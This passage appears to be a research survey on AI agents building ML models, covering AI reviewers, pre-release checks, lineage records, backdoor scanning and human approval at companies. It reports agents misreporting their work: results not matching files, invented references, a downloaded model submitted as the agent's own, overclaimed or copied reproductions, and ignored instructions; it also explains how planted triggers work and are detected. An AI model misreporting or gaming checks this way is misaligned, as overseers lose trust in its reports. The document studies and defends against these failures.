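The human sample had 100 accepted and 100 rejected papers. The AI reviewer therefore agreed with the conference 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This gives a kappa of only 0.24. Conference decisions are partly luck, so even an excellent reviewer would not reach a kappa of 1.

Each of the three agents then reviewed all 117 papers with read-only access to the code, logs and results. Average scores fell by 0.85 points for Claude Code, 0.42 for Codex and 0.86 for Kimi Code, and Claude Code's lead over Codex shrank from 0.52 points to 0.09.

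Two of the researchers inspected each paper and its files. The reported results or settings did not match the files in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's. Invented or incorrect references appeared in 8% of Codex's papers, 36% of Claude Code's and 72% of Kimi Code's. The researchers concluded that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a leading conference, although the AI reviewer that read only the papers had accepted about 23 of them.

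The reviewers with access to the files were still too generous. Like the paper-only reviewer, they gave credit for honestly reporting negative results, which human reviewers would not count as a strength. A third of their reviews came from the agent that had written the paper, which may have made them more lenient. The human inspectors could see the AI reviews, so their judgment was not fully independent.

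### AlphaLab's Critic

AI review has worked better on the narrower job of checking evaluation code. In AlphaLab, an agent called the Builder writes the evaluator before experiments begin. The Critic, an agent that has not seen the Builder's conversation, then checks the code for data leakage, use of future information and errors in the metric. The Builder must fix any critical fault the Critic finds. If there are none, a third agent, the Tester, writes and runs automated tests.

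In AlphaLab's exchange-rate forecasting, this process caught the volatility calculation that used a future closing price. It took three rounds, and the Tester confirmed the repair. In traffic forecasting, the Critic noticed that the input for the first test period could include some of the hours the model had to forecast. It also found an error measure based on a weekly cycle, where the standard benchmark uses a daily one. The Builder corrected both, and all 23 automated tests then passed. The whole process took about 40 minutes, a small part of a campaign.

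These catches show that a separate AI reviewer can prevent serious mistakes, as Amazon's Code Fixer also did. The Critic's reliability is unclear, because Hogan and colleagues do not report how many faults it missed or how many of its complaints were wrong. It probably missed at least one fault, since the electricity campaign later produced implausibly low errors. The Critic also doesn't judge the direction of the research, and the researchers estimate that about one campaign in five would benefit from a person redirecting the search.

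AlphaLab limits the number of review rounds because a language model told to find problems will keep finding them. The Builder and Critic resolved all substantive problems within five to ten rounds, and the remaining complaints were about style or trivial details.

Suppose the code has six faults, and in each round the Critic has a 50% chance of finding each remaining fault but also makes two mistaken complaints. In the first round, three of its five complaints will be correct on average. By the fifth round, only about one in twelve will be. The Builder will then mostly be changing correct code, which could introduce new faults.

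Requiring evidence helps identify which complaints are real, which a limit on rounds doesn't do. AutoResearchEval required its judge to support each problem it reported with something checkable, such as a line number, a file name or an exact value.

### Why teams check less

Adding agents to a project does not guarantee that any of them will check the whole result. In November, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager agent divided the programming among eight coding agents (*Aligning AI Teams*, 2026).

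One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The researchers therefore used a single agent's compromise as their standard.

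With Claude Mythos Preview, the catch rate of the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less with two weaker models. On a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, the gap was smallest with Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 points with the other models. A stronger model therefore does not reliably make a team safer.

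Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, in which members of a group fail to act because the problem seems to be someone else's job. On the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program and less likely to discover that it harmed patients. When they did discover the harm, they were less likely to try to fix it. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents.

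The evidence from the recommender was weaker because the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. In the sepsis analysis, the AI that recorded the behaviours also knew how each run had ended. It had to quote evidence from the transcripts, but knowing the outcomes could still have made the connection look stronger than it was.

Reviews by separate reviewers, other coders or the manager did not reliably close the gap between the teams and the single agent. Telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat. The best remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work, and to make one coder responsible for the safety of the complete program, with permission to change any file. This brought most teams close to the single agent's results, although a gap of 8 points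 remained with Opus 4.6 on the recommender.

The responsible agent does not have to be one of the coders. In a separate test on consulting proposals, Opus 4.1 teams with an independent ethics lead who had authority over the team did better on ethics than a single agent. All of these experiments used Claude models, so other models may behave differently. Still, a model-development team that gives data, training and evaluation to different agents could easily have the same problem, with each part passing its own review but no one testing the complete pipeline.

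### Which reviews to hand over

An AI reviewer can now do much of the work of comparing claims with evidence. It can check reported numbers against result files, the described method against the code, and references against databases. It can also look for leakage and metric errors before compute-heavy training begins, and rerun calculations that need little compute. People should still decide whether the experiments are sufficient, whether the metric reflects what users need, and whether to accept the result. The AI reviewers that Zhang and colleagues tested were too generous in their overall judgments, and the later studies do not show that newer models have overcome this.

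The reviewer should start in a new session, without the author's reasoning, and preferably run on a model from another developer. The judge with full access in AutoResearchEval missed 19% of the failures that the experts found. Two reviewers with that miss rate would together miss less than 4% if their mistakes were unrelated, but still 19% if they always missed the same failures. Two copies of one model are likely to miss many of the same failures, so adding a different model will usually catch more than adding a second copy.

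The reviewer also needs the code, the settings, the raw results, the complete run logs and a record of each use of the evaluator. It should be able to rerun the work on a copy. When it finds a serious fault, the harness should block the model until the author fixes the fault, withdraws the claim or gets a person to overrule the reviewer. The model may still have faults when the reviewer finds none, so people should occasionally plant known faults to measure how many the reviewer misses.

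## What checks should an agent-made model pass before anyone relies on it?

An AI reviewer can examine only the evidence that a run has left behind. Some faults appear only when people do something new with the model, such as training it again from scratch or testing it on data that the agent never saw. A team that wants to rely on an agent's model should therefore put it through a series of checks:

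| Check | Fault it catches |
|---|---|
| 1. Lock the evaluator, and confirm that it has not changed | The agent altered how the score works |
| 2. Trace the weights to the stated code and data | The model is a download, or comes from a different run |
| 3. Rebuild the model in a clean environment | The result depends on a leftover file or an unrecorded setting |
| 4. Search for data leakage | Evaluation data reached the training process |
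| 5. Train again with new random seeds | The reported run was lucky |
| 6. Score once on held-out test data | The agent's choices suit only the validation data |
| 7. Test protected metrics, subgroups and unusual inputs | A better average hides harm to some users |
| 8. Test for unsafe behaviour, and for planted triggers if outside data or weights went in | Training removed a safeguard or added a hidden behaviour |
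| 9. Release to a small share of users, with a way back | The offline score does not predict real use |

Each check depends on the ones before it. Scores can't be trusted if the agent has changed the evaluator, so the first check is whether it has. The held-out data gives a fair test only the first time it is used, so the team should save it until the first five checks no longer reveal faults.

### LinkedIn's gates

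LinkedIn uses a series of gates, checks that a model must pass before work on it continues. In the system that Ray and colleagues described in November 2026, agents rewrite the company's older models in PyTorch and also build new ones. Each model goes through four gates:

1. The model trains for 30 steps on one GPU, while a program checks that it can learn at all.
2. If the model is a copy of one built in TensorFlow, an older software library, both versions receive the same inputs and the program compares their outputs. It compares predicted probabilities instead of final labels, because 0.51 and 0.99 could both count as "yes".
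3. An engineer reviews the code and must approve it before training begins on the full data and several GPUs.
4. The trained model takes LinkedIn's standard offline tests. A new model has to reach the target in its specification.

Of 115 runs, 92 finished full training, and 77 of those passed the quality test. So 67% of runs produced an acceptable model, and 16% of the finished models failed the test. Some of the 15 that failed may have predicted well, because a TensorFlow copy also fails if it does not match the original closely enough.

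The first stage, in which the agent writes and repairs the code, took a median of four iterations and 6.3 hours. A tenth of the runs needed 32 hours or more. The median time from start to exported model, including the engineer's review, was 2.4 days.

The match score for TensorFlow copies lets tidy code partly make up for different predictions. Agreement between the outputs counts for 35% of the score, agreement on the task's main metric for 20%, and the ability to train, code style and similar structure for 15% each. A copy needs 90 points out of 100, which it would reach with an output score of only 71.4 if it had full marks on everything else. A separate minimum for the output score would prevent this.

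A second agent loop, which tries to improve models that already work, improved 28 of 100 production pipelines on held-out data. The harness uses this data only to compare the final choice with the original model, and never feeds the result back into the search. This is the right procedure, but Ray and colleagues do not report how the gains compared with the noise. A change with no real effect would still beat the original about half the time, so a few of the 28 improvements may be due to chance.

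Ray and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. They have not tested whether the weights and the 90-point threshold predict a model's performance after full training. The inputs used to adjust a copy can overlap with those used to score it. The researchers also ran no online tests, so a model that matches the old one offline could still behave differently with real users.

### Lineage

Lineage is the record that links a trained model to the exact code, data and settings that produced it. Without it, a good score may belong to a model the agent didn't train. One agent in PostTrainBench submitted a model it had downloaded, and that model was good, so it would have passed any test of quality.

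The harness should write this record, not the agent. For each training job, it can store:

- the version of the code and of every installed package;
- the settings, the random seed and the type of hardware;
- a fingerprint of each data file, of the starting weights and of the finished weights. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file's contents, and changing a single byte changes the code.

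Before release, a script computes the fingerprint of the model about to go live and looks it up in the record. If the fingerprint is missing, the model did not come from a recorded job.

Human researchers rarely keep such complete records. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an AI agent audit 100 randomly chosen papers from a leading machine-learning conference (*Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*). Code was available for 87 papers, but the agent found the code behind every result it traced in only eight. Eleven researchers checked 120 of the discrepancies it reported and judged only 1.7% of them incorrect, so the reported discrepancies are mostly real, though the agent may have missed other problems.

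A model can also inherit weights from an earlier model. LinkedIn often starts a converted model with weights copied from its TensorFlow original, which quickly shows whether the conversion works. Before the model can go into use, the system retrains it without the copied weights, so the final weights depend only on the new code and the recorded data.

### A clean rebuild

Matching fingerprints show that nobody has changed the files. They do not show that this code, run on this data, produces a model this good. To find out, the team has to run it again:

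1. Start a new machine with only the recorded packages, no internet access and none of the files from the original run.
2. Fetch the recorded code and data, and check their fingerprints.
3. Run one command that carries out the whole process, with the original seed.
4. Score the new model with the locked evaluator and compare the two scores.

The retrained model's weights will often differ slightly from the original's, because GPUs add numbers in varying order and round the results. The two models' scores should still differ by no more than scores normally vary between repeated runs. If the new score is much lower, the original probably depended on something outside the record, such as a file left over from an earlier experiment.

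A rebuild takes as much compute as the original training job, and it repeats any mistake in the code. The repeat runs with new seeds should come after the rebuild, because if the team changed the seed and the environment together, it could not tell which had caused a lower score.

### Can agents do the rebuilding?

*RECLAIM* tested this on 100 papers from the same conference. For each paper, the agent had to reproduce one result within a set tolerance. An AI auditor traced every reported number back to the program that produced it.

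| What the papers' authors had released | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 41% |
| Code and data, so the agent had to train the model | 27% |
| No code, so the agent had to write it | 15% |

More computing time probably would not have helped much, since failed attempts used only 29% of their allotted time on average. But *RECLAIM* ran each agent only once per paper and left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost. Nobody repeated the experiments by hand on the same machines, so problems in the papers, rather than the agents, may have caused some of the failures.

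*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the opposite result on CORE-Bench v1.1, a set of 39 tasks in which agents rerun a paper's code. The best agent solved all of them and the next four solved 97%. These agents ran on stronger models, but the tasks were also easier because the benchmark's designers chose only papers whose code was known to run.

A model developed under a good harness should have its code, data and package versions on record, as the CORE-Bench papers do. An ordinary script can then rebuild it. If an agent has to repair something before the script will run, the record was incomplete, and the team should correct the record and start the rebuild again.

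In both studies, the agents judged their own success badly. In *RECLAIM*, they claimed 128 reproductions, but the auditor confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 and the auditor confirmed 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 and the auditor confirmed 27. On CORE-Bench, five agents reported an average confidence of 32% but succeeded 93% of the time, and their confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

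In nine *RECLAIM* runs, the agent also reported a result that came with the released code without reproducing it. Nadgir and colleagues found 20 tasks in the original CORE-Bench that allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from a stored output. The clean machine must therefore contain no old results.

A second rebuild is worthwhile if much depends on the model. In *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, Abid describes an event where 1,221 people used coding agents to check conference papers. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 of the 2,226 papers.

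### How large a gain has to be

The held-out test is only a sample of the cases that the model will meet. Its standard error is the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar examples. For a model with accuracy *p* on *n* examples, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

At 80% accuracy on 1,000 examples, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) = 0.0126, or 1.3 percentage points. If an old and a new model each take a separate test of this size, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(1.3² + 1.3²), or 1.8 points. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, about 3.5 points. A measured gain of one point is therefore compatible with anything from a 2.5-point loss to a 4.5-point gain, so it does not show that the new model is better.

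Sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of test examples. A test would need about 25,000 examples for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true one-point gain.

A paired comparison gets more from the same data. Both models answer the same questions, and the team looks only at the questions on which they differ. An unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores and largely cancels out. If only the new model is right on *b* examples and only the old one is right on *c*, the standard error of the difference is

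√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*.

In each row of this table, the old model is right on 800 of the 1,000 examples and the new one on 810:

| Only the new model is right | Only the old model is right | Standard error of the gain | Gain divided by its standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 162 | 152 | 1.8 points | 0.6 |
| 30 | 20 | 0.7 points | 1.4 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.4 points | 2.2 |

In the first row, the two models make unrelated mistakes, so pairing doesn't help. Only the last row exceeds 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the models differ on 5% of examples, as in the middle row, the team needs about 3,900 examples instead of 25,000 for an 80% chance of detecting a true one-point gain.

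How much pairing helps depends on how similar the models are. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of language models and found that the paired standard error is usually about as large as that of a single model's score, which would be 1.3 points here instead of 1.8. In tests of image models on clean and altered pictures, *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) found that pairing cut the standard error by about 40% for digital distortions but by less than 10% in one extreme condition. An agent's candidate often differs from the incumbent by only a few changes, so pairing should work relatively well for it.

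These formulas treat every example as independent. Ten questions about the same passage, or fifty purchases by the same customer, carry less information than the same number of unrelated examples. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on one reading test. Treating each passage or customer as a single unit when computing the error corrects the problem.

Repeating runs with new seeds does not reduce the error from the test set, because every version is scored on the same examples. This error matters most if the team will use one particular set of weights. If the team will retrain the model every month, the gain also has to hold across seeds.

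The team should send one model to the held-out test. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows that comparing several models requires a further correction. If the model fails and the agent learns its score before trying again, the next model needs a new test set.

### Averages that hide harm

Suppose 5% of users speak a minority language and the new model's accuracy for them falls from 80% to 60%. This lowers overall accuracy by one point, but a 1.1-point gain for everyone else would more than offset it. The held-out score would rise, and anyone who checked only that score would miss the drop.

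A random test of 1,000 examples would contain only about 50 from this group. At 80% accuracy, the standard error for 50 examples is 5.7 points, so a large fall in accuracy could look like noise. The team has to collect extra examples for each group it wants to protect. With 400 examples from a group, the standard error is 2 points.

Before it sees any results, the team should set a limit on the acceptable loss in each protected metric, such as the model's speed or its rate of false alarms. The test should then show that any loss is within that limit. Finding no significant loss is not enough, because a small test often misses real losses. If the measured change is +0.2 points with a standard error of 0.7, the 95% range runs from −1.2 to +1.6. That range includes losses of more than one point, so the test has not shown that a one-point limit is met. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition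 Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses tests of this kind to check whether a model's behaviour has stayed the same.

Detecting rare failures requires many tests. If a model makes no serious mistake on *n* independent inputs, its true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Three hundred tests without a serious mistake therefore show only that the rate is probably below 1%, so a service with a million requests a day could still fail nearly 10,000 times a day.

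Unusual inputs can also reveal that a model has learned a shortcut. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), from a US intelligence research programme, describes models that associate cows with grass because most training photographs show them together. A test set from the same source has the same bias, so a model that relies on the shortcut still scores well. A photograph of a cow on a beach would expose the problem. The report calls such shortcuts "natural trojans" because an attacker could exploit them in the same way as deliberately planted trojans.

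### Unsafe behaviour and planted triggers

Because retraining can remove a language model's learned refusals, the team should run the same safety tests before and after it.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor in a model, so that a trigger word, phrase or topic makes it behave in a way the attacker chose. The model behaves normally otherwise. An unattended agent could introduce a backdoor by downloading a poisoned dataset or starting from poisoned weights. According to *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), tests on ordinary inputs do not find backdoors, which can also survive safety training.

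Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that a model file can contain malicious code that attackers have added and that runs as soon as someone loads the model. Ordinary malware scanners look for such code, but they cannot find a behaviour stored in the weights.

For that, Microsoft built a separate scanner, which needs access to the weights but no knowledge of the trigger. It uses the fact that poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them:

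1. It gives the model the special markers that normally frame a conversation. This often makes the model repeat pieces of its training data.
2. It picks out suspicious strings from this text.
3. It tests each string for typical effects of a trigger. For example, the model may concentrate on the string and ignore the rest of the prompt, or give almost the same answer every time.
4. It returns a ranked list of likely triggers.

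*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose trigger produced a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the scanner could raise no false alarms even if its actual false-alarm rate were 20%.

If one model in 100 had such a trigger, a clean scan would lower the chance that a given model has one to about one in 800. But that estimate holds only for triggers like those in the test. Microsoft says the scanner works less well when the trigger leads to varied outputs, such as different pieces of insecure code. The first step can also fail. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) planted a trigger connected with Harry Potter, then let the model write 512 texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the trigger.

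In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 poisoned models to compare detection methods. They assumed that the defender knows which behaviour to fear, such as answering harmful requests, but not what triggers it. The most successful method simply added each of about 24,000 candidate tokens to 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the feared behaviour followed. It ranked the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 cases. Three methods that search for a trigger by mathematical optimisation never found it.

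Real defenders would do worse, because Hughes and colleagues had put the correct trigger on the list and tried it in the correct position. A list of single tokens also misses longer phrases. Testing all 576 million two-token combinations of 24,000 tokens on 150 prompts each would take about 86 billion model calls. Some of the poisoned models had no trigger phrase and instead wrote negatively about a particular person whenever that person came up.

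Searches for planted triggers also find jailbreaks, which are inputs that defeat a model's safeguards although nobody planted them. In one poisoned safety classifier, 97% of random tokens changed the label from "unsafe" to "safe", so the real trigger did not stand out. A team should reject such a model whether or not anyone tampered with it.

A newer method looks for a backdoor trigger without running the model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) computed a statistic from the weights and found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary cases. The models were small and old by current standards, and Khilar also showed that an attacker can defeat the method.

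None of these methods can show that a model has no trigger. They are weakest when the attacker knows the test, or when the trigger is an idea or a situation instead of a few words. Removing a trigger is no more certain, since Reese and colleagues found that traces may remain. If a scan raises a credible alarm, the team should discard the weights and train again from a trusted source. Keeping poisoned material out is much easier, and the team can do it by restricting the agent to approved datasets and starting models and recording their fingerprints.

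### A small release with a way back

Offline tests use recorded data, but a deployed model changes what happens next. A recommender, for example, determines which books customers see and so influences which ones they buy. The last check is to give the new model to a small random share of users and compare them with users who still have the old one.

Large faults show up quickly. If 5% of users normally buy something and the new model halves that rate, a test with about 500 users has an 80% chance of detecting the drop, if the comparison group is much larger. Detecting a drop from 5% to 4.75% with the same reliability takes about 60,000 users. The team should therefore start by giving the new model to a very small share of users to catch serious failures, then increase the share in steps until the test is large enough to detect the differences that matter.

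The team has to have a way to switch back to the old model before the release starts. The old model should stay loaded, and an automatic rule should return users to it when errors, complaints or a protected metric cross a set limit. The agent that developed the new model should not be able to change that rule. Switching back does not remove data that the new model has already influenced, so the team should label those records and keep them out of later training until it has decided whether to accept the model.

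## Which human decisions have been removed in practice, and which remain?

Companies that develop production models with agents have mostly stopped using engineers to write the code, start the training jobs and deal with failures. People still choose the goal and approve the full release. Companies differ most in how they handle the first test on real users, which comes just before release. At YouTube, an agent can start this test without a person's approval.

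Three systems show the range of human involvement. Zhang and colleagues built AutoLR for NetEase's gaming-community app. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at YouTube. Meta's company post *Ranking Engineer Agent (REA)* (2026) describes an agent that develops ad-ranking models.

| Decision | AutoLR | YouTube | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and evaluator | Engineers | Engineers choose the final metrics, but the agent may rewrite the training reward | Engineers set the direction |
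| Starting costly training | Fixed programs, after checking the code | The agent | An engineer approves the plan and the computing budget |
| Handling failures during the run | Programs and agents, with engineers for ambiguous cases | The agent | The agent, within set limits |
| Testing a model on some users | Engineers | The agent | Not stated |
| Full release | Engineers, at a formal review | A person reviews the test results | People give final approval |

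### Who decides what in AutoLR

An engineer first fixes the target metrics, the evaluation procedure, the metrics that must not get worse and the parts of the code that agents may change. AutoLR then works through these steps without a person:

1. Agents with different specialities, such as network architecture or the behaviour of the app's users, each propose changes without seeing the others' ideas. They merge similar proposals, and other agents look for flaws in the ones that remain.
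2. An ordinary program draws up a shortlist that covers several kinds of change. The agents put it in order, and the program takes the top proposal unless the record of past experiments counts against it.
3. An agent writes the code, and may edit only the files that the proposal named. Programs check that the change leaves the evaluation alone, then run tests, train the model and extract the scores.
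4. A program decides whether to keep, store or discard the change.

The record in step 2 includes a success rate for each kind of change, which the program calculates as (successes + 1) / (attempts + 2). One success in one attempt therefore counts as 67% instead of 100%, so a single lucky result has less influence on what the system tries next.

The language models in AutoLR can only make proposals. Only a program can start a job, record a score or change the stored code. Engineers step in when a failure is ambiguous or when business requirements change.

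Engineers then choose which finished candidates to test on a limited share of users. A meeting called Launch Review decides on full release, using the offline scores, the test results, the protected metrics and the state of the code. A model with a lucky score can still start the KEEP ratchet and waste later experiments, but it reaches users only if an engineer selects it. Zhang and colleagues eventually want to automate the online tests and the release too.

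### Nine launches that do not add up

NetEase has records of nine Launch Reviews for AutoLR's models in the two feeds that the paper studied. The table gives each model's effect compared with users who had the old model at the time:

| Launch | Feed | Share of users who consume content | Total time | Valid views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard | +1.15% | Flat | Flat |
| 2 | Standard | +0.34% | +1.41% | Flat |
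| 3 | Standard | +2.06% | +1.73% | +2.16% |
| 4 | Video | Flat | +1.51% | +1.65% |
| 5 | Standard | +0.42% | +1.10% | Flat |
| 6 | Standard | +0.85% | +1.01% | Flat |
| 7 | Video | Flat | +1.30% | Flat |
| 8 | Standard | +0.93% | +1.66% | +1.74% |
| 9 | Video | Flat | +1.11% | Flat |

The time column sums to 10.83%, but Zhang and colleagues warn that this total does not measure AutoLR's combined effect. Six launches were on one feed and three were on the other, so the percentages are shares of different amounts of use. Each launch was also measured at a different time, against its own control group. An early gain may have faded before a later launch, or two changes may have captured part of the same improvement.

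The records don't include confidence intervals or the number of candidates engineers tested online but didn't launch. If engineers launched only the best of many, luck would have inflated the measured gains, as it does in offline searches. "Flat" also includes metrics that a review did not report separately, so the records could omit small losses. The launches are good evidence that AutoLR's models can pass human review, but weak evidence of how much those models improved the app.

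### Can a model reach users without a person's approval?

YouTube's system has two agents, both running on Google's Gemini models. The Offline Agent runs every five minutes to propose changes, start training jobs and score the results. Once a day, the Online Agent ranks all candidates and picks the most promising. It trains them, assigns them a share of YouTube's live traffic, collects the results and stops testing candidates that have dropped in the ranking.

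According to Wang and colleagues, engineers only have to supply the initial research idea and review the final test results. A new model can therefore reach some users without anyone approving that particular model. A person sees the results before full release, but the paper does not describe how that review works or how often reviewers reject a model.

The Online Agent's prompt sets limits, for example that one metric must not rise by more than 1%. Wang and colleagues do not say whether a separate program enforces these limits. Enforcing them in a program would be safer, since agents in other systems have forgotten or reinterpreted written rules.

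The agents also have some control over the goal, because they edit the reward, the formula that sets which outcomes the ranking model optimizes for. People still choose the final business metrics, and the agents look for a reward that improves them. They found a new signal, whether a user is actively engaging with the site, that raised the main YouTube-wide metric by 0.05%.

In another case, the agent tuned four numbers in the reward using only live tests on users, with no offline score. In two weeks it found a combination that improved both main metrics, which engineers had failed to do in several months. However, the agent could reject a bad combination only after trying it on users.

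Wang and colleagues report nine launches, seven of them on one part of YouTube, with confidence intervals for each. The YouTube-wide effects were small, at most 0.08%, and three of the nine were too close to zero to detect. Two of those three launches made training faster, the first by four times and the second by two times, so an unchanged metric was a good result. On average, the agents' launches did better on the YouTube-wide metric than 64% of the launches that engineers had developed by hand in the previous six months.

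Meta involves engineers earlier, before the agent runs experiments. An engineer works with the agent on a plan, and the agent estimates the GPU cost and waits for the engineer to confirm it. Engineers also go through a checklist before granting access to data and tools. Over days or weeks, the agent then tests ideas separately, combines the promising ones and spends the rest of the budget on the best combination. It pauses or stops when it reaches the spending limit.

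Meta reports that three engineers produced launch proposals for eight models, work that used to take two engineers per model, or 16 in total. This matches the company's claim of a fivefold gain, but Meta does not say in the post how many of the proposals passed final approval. Meta also claims to have doubled average accuracy across six models, but this figure is hard to interpret because the company does not define the measure or the baseline.

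At LinkedIn, too, engineers approve the code before full training, when computing becomes expensive. None of these companies describes a system that releases a model to all users without human involvement.

### How good is an agent's own judgement?

In these companies, people had already decided what would count as an improvement. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, an agent had to decide that itself while working on the same questions as two unpublished papers. The papers' authors rejected its work. The researchers call this method a shadow evaluation. Because the papers are unpublished, the agent cannot have seen the answers in training or find them online.

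One question was about the personas that a language model can adopt and how well people can control them. The other required designing a detector that warns when the data a model receives no longer resembles its training data. Each agent had six days and $3,000 for model calls, within which it could delegate work to other agents and ask several AI reviewers for comments.

The researchers had to repair one fault in the harness, but the agents solved every other engineering problem themselves, including a missing system folder that kept crashing four rented machines. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

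The original authors also found the agents' initial ideas reasonable. The problems that led to the rejections came afterwards:

- **Giving up too early.** The agent on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches to the detector and dropped them all within 14 hours. It then argued that no such detector could exist, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".
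- **Ignoring the point of criticism.** In about fifteen rounds of self-review, the AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded with caveats and narrower claims instead of better experiments.
- **Leaving resources unused.** One agent spent just over a third of its budget for model calls and the other about 40%, although both could check the balance at any time.
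- **Losing instructions.** Both papers exceeded the page limit, which would have meant automatic rejection at the conference. The agents also ignored rules about how long to explore, and only one used the paid review that both had been told to get.

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had misrepresented experiments to reach a better conclusion, whereas the agents in InnovationEval had. Helper agents misreported results five times, and the lead agent caught it each time. An honest agent can still need a person to judge whether its evidence is good enough.

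The design has other limits besides the small sample and the lack of blind review. The reviewers had already answered the questions themselves, so they may have preferred their own approach. The task also required a paper and did not let the agent report failure, which may have encouraged the weak negative findings. The original authors had spent months on their work and used far more GPU time than the agent.

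*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, calls its findings tentative and discloses that some of its researchers are known for arguing that runaway AI self-improvement is unlikely to come soon. The researchers have released the reviews and much of the agents' work so that other experts can check their judgement.

The researchers repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding tool to test whether the harness had caused the first agent's problems. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left little for testing the best one properly or writing the paper. It did find a real dataset in which the data had shifted, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. But the researchers judged that it, too, had made no new contribution.

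The team could not test Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research. Stronger models have come out since, so these failures may already be less common.

### What the laboratories report about themselves

The best-known example of an agent developing a commercial language model comes from OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that a researcher gave Sol a short, loosely worded prompt. Sol then had to find the right training settings, choose GPUs, start post-training Luna (a smaller model in the same family), and check that everything was running.

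An OpenAI employee, Jason Liu, later said that most of the settings already existed from Sol's own post-training. Sol adapted them to the smaller model, Luna, which Liu thought would have taken two researchers about two extra weeks. But people had already designed the method and decided to train Luna. The recommendation companies divide the work similarly, with people making the initial decisions and an agent handling the intermediate steps.

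OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that Sol scored 57.9% on an internal set of AI research tasks, compared with 41.7% for GPT-5.5. The tasks include debugging research systems and improving another model. During internal testing, researchers generated more than twice as much text per day with GPT-5.6 as they ever had with GPT-5.5. OpenAI acknowledges that usage figures alone do not measure research progress.

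The companies' safety assessments are more cautious than their announcements. OpenAI judges in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that none of the GPT-5.6 models reaches its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. R&D World reports that METR also tested Sol and concluded that it does not make fully automated AI research possible.

Anthropic judged in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers". In its September system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, it also rated that model well below its human researchers and engineers. Anthropic was assessing its own products, and a higher rating could oblige it to add safeguards, so outside tests such as METR's are stronger evidence.

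Anthropic also said in June that humans made less than 10% of the directional decisions in its research, according to The Decoder. Its two statements can both be true despite seeming to conflict, because a count of decisions does not measure how much each one matters. A person makes one decision in choosing the research question, and the agent may then make hundreds about how to pursue it.

### The case for removing people

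The main argument for removing human approval of each experiment is speed. At YouTube, engineers ran one to ten experiments a week by hand, and the agents run about a hundred. If an engineer needed an hour to approve each one (an assumed figure), the approvals would take about 100 hours a week, the full working time of two and a half people.

Even a small human share can limit the whole process. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole process becomes

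1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

times faster. This is Amdahl's law. Suppose agents do 80% of the work a hundred times faster and people do the other 20% at their usual pace. The whole process is then only 4.8 times faster. The researchers behind the shadow evaluations use this law to argue that AI progress may stay gradual, but it also explains why companies want to remove the last human steps.

Reviewers are also expensive compared with agents. Model calls cost about $20,000 over six months for YouTube's system and 3 to 4 yuan, or roughly half a dollar, per iteration for AutoLR. Training is extra in both cases, but costs the same whether a person or an agent proposes the experiment.

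A person who has to approve a hundred similar experiments a week will probably stop reading them closely. The review then still delays the work but gives the company little protection, and the recorded approval may make others less careful.

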